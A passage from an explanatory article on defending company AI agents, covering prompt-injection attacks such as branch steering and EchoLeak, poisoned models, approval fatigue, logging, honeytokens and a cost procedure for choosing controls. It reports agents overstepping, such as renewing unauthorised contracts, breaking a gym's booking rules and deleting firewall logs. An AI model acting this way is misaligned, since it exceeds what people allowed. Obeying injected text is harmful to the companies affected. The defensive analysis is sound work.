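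Its plans were also vulnerable to a different attack. Many plans include a step for closing cookie notices, so an attacker can disguise an advertisement as one. The agent then clicks the advertisement and opens the attacker's website while still following its plan. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering", and it got past both of the extra checks they tried.

### What containment leaves open

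An assistant that can only answer questions can still give a wrong answer, with or without an attacker. If a hidden instruction makes it report that a supplier has changed bank accounts, a clerk may believe the report and pay the new account. The company then loses money even though the assistant can't make payments itself. Meta says its rule doesn't protect against agents' mistakes or against misinformation in their answers.

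Keeping strangers' text away from the planning model doesn't help if the model is poisoned, because a hidden trigger could make it write a harmful plan in response to an ordinary request. Limits in the tools would still help. Garby and colleagues proved that in their system even a fully compromised planning model can't get past the tools' checks, unless its plan marks outside data as trustworthy. This is a good reason to put a spending limit in the payment service, where it applies whatever the model does.

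Permitted actions can also do damage. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a subscription is about to lapse and renews it. The supplier and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a new contract. Sometimes the damage comes from a combination of actions. An agent might save a customer list to a shared folder on Monday and give a contractor access to that folder on Tuesday. Someone who saw only Tuesday's request could reasonably approve it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself.

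### Approvals that people click through

Several of these designs rely on a person to approve risky actions, and people often approve things they shouldn't. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had requested.

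People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones. When a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the user, people blocked 53.9%. A third group wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and blocked only about 40%. Most of their rules required the agent to ask first, and they usually approved the action when it did.

These were unrequested actions rather than attacks, and some looked helpful. In the group that had to approve every action, 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that call, the group blocked about 68% of the unrequested actions. People may also have been less careful because no real money or data was at stake. Even so, a company shouldn't count on an approval prompt to stop nearly every harmful action.

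In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), even software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, which spared them hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear.

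Approval also comes too late to prevent some kinds of harm. If an agent has read sensitive records, a person can still stop it from sending an email, but as OpenAI notes, this doesn't undo the agent's access to the records.

People may pay more attention to permission prompts if they see fewer of them. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach, so an agent can work inside it without asking about every step. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut its coding agent's prompts by 84%. But the sandbox has to be switched on and set up correctly, and Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* notes that it is optional in OpenClaw, whose documentation says the boundary isn't perfect.

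### Lost work and the case for faster feedback

Restrictions cost money even when nobody attacks. Suppose an assistant attempts 10,000 tasks a year, and each completed task saves $5 of someone's time. If CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 13.4 percentage points, as it did for the strongest models, it would cost $6,700 a year. The earlier estimates of the expected yearly loss from a $1 million attack range from $4,000 to $75,000. If CaMeL prevented all of that loss, it would be worth its cost whenever the expected loss exceeded $6,700, as it does across most of the range.

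The calculation assumes that employees keep using the restricted assistant. OpenAI warns that controls that interfere with legitimate work can push people towards tools their employer doesn't supervise. None of the employer's limits apply when an employee pastes customer records into a personal chatbot account.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, agrees with OWASP's advice in principle but expects companies to respond by adding more gates and approval steps. He told ReversingLabs that a security team can review ordinary software before release because its code is fixed, whereas an agent produces new behaviour every time it runs, which nobody can approve in advance. Maccherone would rather detect failures quickly, find their causes and let the system adapt to prevent repeats. He thinks restricting an agent too much also stops it from finding and repairing its own weaknesses.

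This is a strong objection to approval prompts, and Yan's results support it. It is much weaker against least privilege, because a team can set a database to release only one customer's record without predicting what the agent will do. Feedback also works best when someone can reverse the damage. A team can restore a deleted file and prevent the next deletion, but it can't undo the leak of a million customer records.

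The two approaches can apply to different parts of the same job. A coding agent can experiment freely on a separate copy of the software and use failed tests to work out what to change. For this work, it doesn't need the key used to publish releases to customers.

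## Watching for unseen attacks and deciding when to act

The fast feedback that Maccherone recommends works only if somebody notices the attack. Antivirus software recognises much malware by comparing files with earlier samples, but there are no samples of an attack that nobody has used yet. A team therefore has to look for the effects a successful attack would have, such as a file sent to a stranger, a new instruction in an agent's notes, or a login with a password that nobody should be using.

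### What to record

The fullest official advice is ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies recommend monitoring an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs. For the sales assistant described earlier, a useful record of each task would include:

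- the manager's request and the version of the model
- every email, file and saved note the model read, with its author and an unaltered copy
- every tool call, including recipients, attachments and results
- every note the assistant saved, and what it had read beforehand
- every approval and every change to the assistant's permissions

Ordinary email logs already show what the assistant sent. Without a record of what it read, the team might know that a price list went to a stranger but not why. In an example from ASD, an attacker controls a purchasing agent through a minor tool. The agent approves payments under its own trusted identity, so the audit log looks legitimate.

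The agencies also recommend recording the model's reasoning and flagging differences between what an agent says it will do and what it does. These differences are worth investigating, but this check can miss an attack because the model may mistake the attacker's task for the user's and describe it that way. Some providers also don't show customers the full reasoning.

These records are large and repetitive. They also contain copies of everything sensitive that the agent has seen, so they need at least as much protection as the mailbox. The agent shouldn't be able to change them. In another of ASD's examples, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete them until a person has reviewed it.

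### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's assistants read a million documents a day, of which 10 contain hostile instructions, and a detector catches 99% of the hostile documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will raise about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. At five minutes each, checking them all would take about ten people working full-time.

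The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = (h × c) ÷ (h × c + (1 − h) × f)

where *h* is the share of documents that are hostile, *c* is the share of hostile documents the detector catches, and *f* is the share of harmless documents it wrongly flags. When attacks are this rare, improving *c* from 99% to 100% makes almost no difference to the workload, but halving *f* nearly halves it.

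Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% may be optimistic. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) tested ways to detect a model leaking passwords and keys. Four detectors that examined the model's text wrongly flagged between 8% and 18% of harmless cases. A detector that used the model's internal activity wrongly flagged 1.5%, but most customers of a hosted model can't see that activity. At 8%, the company would have 80,000 false alarms a day, but these were small laboratory tests on leaked credentials, so the rates may not apply to incoming email.

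Buyers should also check how many harmless documents a vendor used to measure its false-alarm rate. Chauhan and Revankar used 1,000. By the rule of three, a detector that flags none of 1,000 harmless documents could still have a rate as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms a day for this company. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless documents with no false alarms, ideally from the company's own mail.

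### Checking actions instead of text

Most documents don't lead an assistant to take any action outside the company. Suppose the million documents lead to 20,000 outgoing emails, and the model obeys two of the ten hostile instructions. A rule could flag emails that send a file to an address the company has never used and the user didn't mention. In the next table, this rule has the same error rates as the text detector.

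| | Checking documents | Checking outgoing emails |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked each day | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Attacks among them | 10 | 2 |
| True alarms | About 10 | About 2 |
| False alarms | About 1,000 | About 20 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1% | 9% |

The improvement comes entirely from checking fewer items, a larger share of which are attacks. One person could review 22 alarms in about two hours, so it is practical to hold each email until someone has looked at it. If the company reviewed an alarm only after the file had been sent, it could learn what it had lost but not prevent the loss.

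Checking actions also works for attacks with unfamiliar wording, because the rule doesn't depend on what the hostile email said. It misses the eight instructions that the model didn't obey. Those did no harm, but they are evidence that somebody is attempting an attack, so the text detector should keep running without alerting anyone each time it finds one.

The detector's results can also help sort the action alarms. If an assistant reads ten documents before sending an email, the chance that the detector wrongly flagged at least one is about 1%. At that rate, only about one false action alarm every five days would coincide with a flagged document. The team should check those alarms first but not ignore the rest, since a careful attacker will have worded the malicious text to avoid the detector.

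ASD suggests detecting unusual actions with either fixed rules or a baseline of the agent's normal behaviour. A baseline can catch something nobody thought to write a rule for. But a new agent has no history to build a baseline from, and a model update may change the agent's behaviour enough to cause many false alarms. A team starting out will probably benefit more from three or four rules about the outcomes it most wants to prevent.

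The agencies also recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. This is sensible for permissions to send files or make payments, but an attacker who discovers the rule could trigger it deliberately to disable the agent. Blocking only the ability involved in the suspicious behavior is safer than shutting down the whole agent.

Action alerts can be useful even without an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. A detector for hostile text would have found none, but an alert on changes to other customers' bookings could have caught the removal.

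Alerts on the assistant's actions won't catch a false answer, such as the supplier's changed bank account in the earlier example. The company has to check for false answers like this in its payment process.

### Planting false credentials

Defenders can plant a honeytoken, which is something with no legitimate use, and watch for anyone who accesses it. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits Spitzner with formalising the idea and describing four kinds: fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. For an email assistant, a team might put a message with an invented server password in the mailbox. The password opens nothing, but any attempt to use it alerts the security team.

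A filter can also scan everything the assistant sends out for the password. The filter gives an earlier warning than an alert on logins, but it may miss the password if the model encodes it or leaks it one character at a time. The login alert works however the password got out, but only if the thief tries it.

Chauhan and Revankar give a formula for the chance of catching an attacker who takes one credential at random:

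chance of detection = k ÷ (m + k) × (1 − b)

Here *k* is the number of planted credentials, *m* is the number of real ones the model can see, and *b* is the chance that the detector misses a planted one. With two real credentials, eight planted ones and a 5% miss rate, the chance of detection is 8/10 × 0.95 = 76%.

They call this a modelling assumption, and it fails if the attacker can tell which credential is real, perhaps because a tool's description names it. An attacker who takes all ten will certainly take a planted one. Better still, the company can keep every real credential in ordinary software that the model can't read, as the researchers' prototype does. Then *m* is zero, and a fooled model can leak only false credentials.

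*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) applies the idea to tools. Its open-source detector offers an agent fake tools with names such as "admin_shell" and treats any call to one as a confirmed injection, with "one hundred percent precision". That figure is probably too high, because a model that hits a permission error might call such a tool without an attacker's involvement. The fake tools would also miss attacks written for the product's real ones, such as the more carefully aimed payloads on GitHub.

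Some attackers will recognise planted credentials as bait, as they can with decoy servers, so an untouched credential is only weak evidence that nobody has got in. Planted credentials are still easy to set up, and they rarely raise false alarms if the team tells its testers about them and configures its backup software to skip them.

### Searching old logs

When researchers publish a new attack, a security team can check whether somebody has already used it against the company. Searching for the exact text from the publication is a reasonable first step but will miss reworded versions, so the team should also search for the attack's sequence of actions. For EchoLeak, that sequence would be an assistant reading an outside email and then producing an image link with an unusually long address.

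A team can search only as far back as its records go. EchoLeak became public about five months after researchers had it working, and Microsoft had already fixed it by then. A company that kept records for 30 days could have searched, at most, the last few weeks before the fix. Keeping every document for a year may be too expensive or raise privacy problems, but a team could keep tool calls, addresses and document fingerprints for a year and the full text for 90 days.

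Before trusting a search that finds no attacks, the team should run a harmless copy of the attack in a test account and check that the search finds it. It should then record which dates and systems the search covered. Calculations based on a clean history need a specific finding, such as "no matches in the assistant's records from March to November", rather than a general statement that no attacks have been seen.

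### What threat intelligence can add

Companies also learn about attacks from one another through threat intelligence, the practice of collecting and sharing information about attackers and their methods. Much of this information consists of indicators of compromise, which are evidence that a system may have been attacked. An indicator might be the address of a criminal's server or the hash of a file. A hash is a short code calculated from the file's contents that can be used to identify it.

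*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski et al., 2026) examines how threat intelligence could work for AI. Its clearest examples are ordinary indicators: the hashes of four malicious files from two Hugging Face repositories, the repositories' names and an associated internet address. A team can check every model it downloads against such a list in seconds. But changing a single byte of a file changes its hash, so the hash check finds only exact copies.

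Krawczyk and colleagues suggest identifying altered copies with hashes that stay similar when the files are similar. One method turns features of a model, such as its weights, into a string of ones and zeros and counts the positions where two strings differ. For example, 10110010 and 10110110 differ in one position out of eight, which would suggest that the models are related.

The researchers leave testing such indicators on AI systems to future work. One likely difficulty is that adding a hidden trigger to a popular model changes only a little of it, so the poisoned copy may resemble the safe original more than it resembles any known malicious model. Thousands of harmless adaptations will also resemble the original, so a similarity score would be better at tracing where a model came from than at showing that somebody had poisoned it.

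Krawczyk and colleagues also propose suspicious weights, unusual patterns in training data and altered training scripts as indicators, but there is no agreed definition yet of a suspicious weight. For prompt injection, the indicators that stay useful longest are probably the addresses, accounts and wallets that receive the stolen data or money, because attackers can reword a prompt more easily than they can replace these.

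The next table lists the main sources they reviewed.

| Source | What it offers | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Attackers' techniques in a form that security tools can use | Describes methods more than particular attacks |
| AI Incident Database | 1,366 incidents by March 2026 | Includes car crashes and wrongful arrests, and often lacks technical detail |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports | Covers development but not systems in use |
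| Reports on malicious models | Hashes and internet addresses | Very few cases |
| Collections of prompt injections | Up to about 600,000 examples | Many have missing or unreliable labels |

Krawczyk and colleagues consider the first two the most mature and reliable. ASD also warns that threat intelligence about agents has gaps, partly because industry reports concentrate on people misusing AI platforms. Teams should therefore use these sources to add searches and tests, but they can't rely on them to reveal a new attack before it happens.

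### A procedure for deciding

ASD recommends dozens of controls without ranking them. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out an assistant that reads a sales manager's mailbox. A company that has decided to run one anyway needs a way to choose which controls to adopt first.

For each risk, the team writes down the evidence level, the possible damage, the cost of a control and the time needed to install it. It can then go through these steps:

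1. **Describe one event.** An example is "a stranger's email makes our assistant send out files".
2. **Check that the control is worth its price.** Divide its yearly cost by the damage it would prevent. A $20,000 control against a $1 million loss breaks even at a 2% yearly chance. The team then only has to judge whether the chance could plausibly be that high.
3. **Ask what else the control stops.** If it also prevents attacks or accidents that already happen, install it now.
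4. **Compare the installation time with the likely warning.** If the control takes three months and the warning might last a week, start now.
5. **Otherwise, set a trigger.** Write down what event will reopen the decision, who is watching for it and what that person will do.

Warning time is the time between a sign the team would notice and an attack on its own system. Cline had at most eight days after the researcher published the method. Some attacks come without warning because the first sign is the company's own loss. If the possible damage is severe and no control is affordable, the company can switch off the feature.

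A higher evidence level makes a higher probability of attack more credible, but it doesn't determine whether to act. An attack that has only worked in a laboratory may justify immediate action if the control against it is cheap and slow to install.

### Three risks worked through

The figures in this table are invented, and a real team would substitute its own.

| | Indirect prompt injection | Poisoned model | Text recovery from embeddings |
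|---|---|---|---|
| Event | A stranger's email makes the assistant send out files | A hidden trigger makes a downloaded coding model write unsafe code | A thief rebuilds patients' notes from a clinic's embeddings |
| Evidence | Demonstrated on real products, with hostile payloads found elsewhere | Shown in laboratories, with no known case in a widely used model | Shown in laboratories on short texts |
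| Damage prevented | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Control | Hold files going to new addresses | Keep a second, tested model ready | Add small random changes to the embeddings |
| Yearly cost | $20,000 | $15,000 | $60,000 |
| Time to install | 6 weeks | 3 months | 3 weeks |
| Break-even chance | 2% | 1.5% | 6% |
| Decision | Install now | Start now | Set a trigger |

The break-even chance for **indirect prompt injection** falls within the earlier range of 0.4% to 7.5% for one company's assistants, so that range alone doesn't show whether holding files sent to new addresses is worthwhile. But this control also catches employees' mistakes and some thefts with stolen passwords. Because those already happen, the team should install it without waiting for better evidence about injections.

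With **poisoned models**, the team should first deal with the known attack, which is ordinary malware in a model file. It can accept only file formats that can't run code and record the hash of every model it uses, which takes days. Hidden triggers are harder to deal with because no test reliably finds them, so buying an expensive scanner would be premature. If a popular model were found to be poisoned, the company would have to replace it at once, but testing a replacement takes three months. The company should start testing one now, which would also help if the supplier withdrew the model. A replacement can't undo unsafe code that the first model has already written, so the company still has to limit what its coding agent can publish.

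The clinic can reasonably wait to install the control against text recovery, because it makes searches less accurate and takes only three weeks to install. The clinic should still restrict access to its embeddings as strictly as access to the notes, because this also prevents ordinary theft.

A thief can keep stolen embeddings until recovery methods improve, so if the clinic waits for the first known victim before acting, it may be too late to protect the stolen copies. The clinic would do better to act when a criminal offers to buy embeddings without their documents, when researchers recover long medical notes from embeddings, or when there is a plan to send embeddings to an outside supplier. It could also create a fake patient's record containing an email address used nowhere else, and store the record only as an embedding. A message to that address would strongly suggest that somebody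 had recovered the text.

A trigger needs an observable event, a named person and an action, as in "If CISA, the model's provider or two independent security companies report a hostile email that made an assistant send out files, Priya turns off outside email the same day." "Review if the threat increases" has none of these. Every trigger should also have an expiry date, perhaps six months away, so that the team reviews the decision even if nothing happens.

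### Rehearsing the response

A plan that depends on turning off outside email the same day may fail if nobody knows how to do it. Tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an invented incident, are an inexpensive way to find such gaps. CISA held its first tabletop exercise on AI security in June 2024, with more than 50 specialists from government and industry, and a second that September about an incident in financial services. It used the lessons to write a playbook on how companies and government should share information about AI incidents. ASD's guidance still recommends that playbook.

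CISA's exercises mainly tested co-operation between organisations. A company also has to find out whether it can investigate its own assistant. A two-hour rehearsal could begin with an alert that a price list has gone to an unknown address, after which the organiser asks:

- Who can stop the assistant at 7 p.m. on a Friday, and does stopping it cancel its credentials?
- Which document did the assistant read before it sent the file?
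- Who else received that document, and did their assistants obey it?
- Who at the model's provider will answer the phone?

The organiser should time the answers and then add a difficulty, such as a day of missing records. Participants often assume a switch works, so the team should also try the real one in a test environment. ASD (2026) repeated in July that organisations may need ways to interrupt or halt an agent.

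IQT's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), a set of slides from an investment organisation that works with US intelligence agencies, warns that few organisations are prepared to respond to AI failures. The slides give no figure, and IQT is promoting its own guide, but the warning is plausible because such incidents are new. One of the guidebook's rehearsals concerns bias in a tool that detects deepfakes, so teams can use the same method for failures that involve no attacker.

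The latest US advice covers related problems. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) deals with highly capable agents that exceed their limits without anyone telling them to, and excludes actions that an attacker directed. One of its ten practices, checking and strengthening the containment before restarting the agent, applies equally well after an injection. On 3 December, Eddy (2026) reported in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* that CISA was urging tighter access controls and "advance authorization" in response to intrusions by attackers using AI. A company can likewise decide beforehand who may switch off its own assistants without asking a manager.

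Companies should also check whom they would call in the government, because a contact list from the 2024 exercises may be out of date. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported in November that the new task force didn't include CISA. Experts thought the omission could make it harder for the task force to work with operators of critical infrastructure.

### Two opposite mistakes

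Some teams spend money defending against vivid attacks that nobody uses. The clearest sign is a budget that follows conference talks and headlines. Such a team may own a product that detects self-spreading prompts but be unable to find out what its assistant read on a given day. Its risk register probably lists severity scores without evidence levels, and nobody on the team can name a known attack that the latest purchase would also stop.

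Other teams wait for a first victim. They reject every proposed control because no company has suffered the attack, even when the control would take months to install. Nobody is responsible for their triggers for acting, or the only trigger is a public disaster. They may also say they have seen no attacks without keeping the logs that could show one.

A team can make both mistakes at once, since money spent on a dramatic threat isn't available for basic logging. It can check by reviewing the last five proposals it accepted and the last five it rejected. Somebody should be able to say what each accepted proposal would be worth if the new attack never came. For each rejected one, the team should be able to name the event that would change the decision and show that the company would still have time to act.
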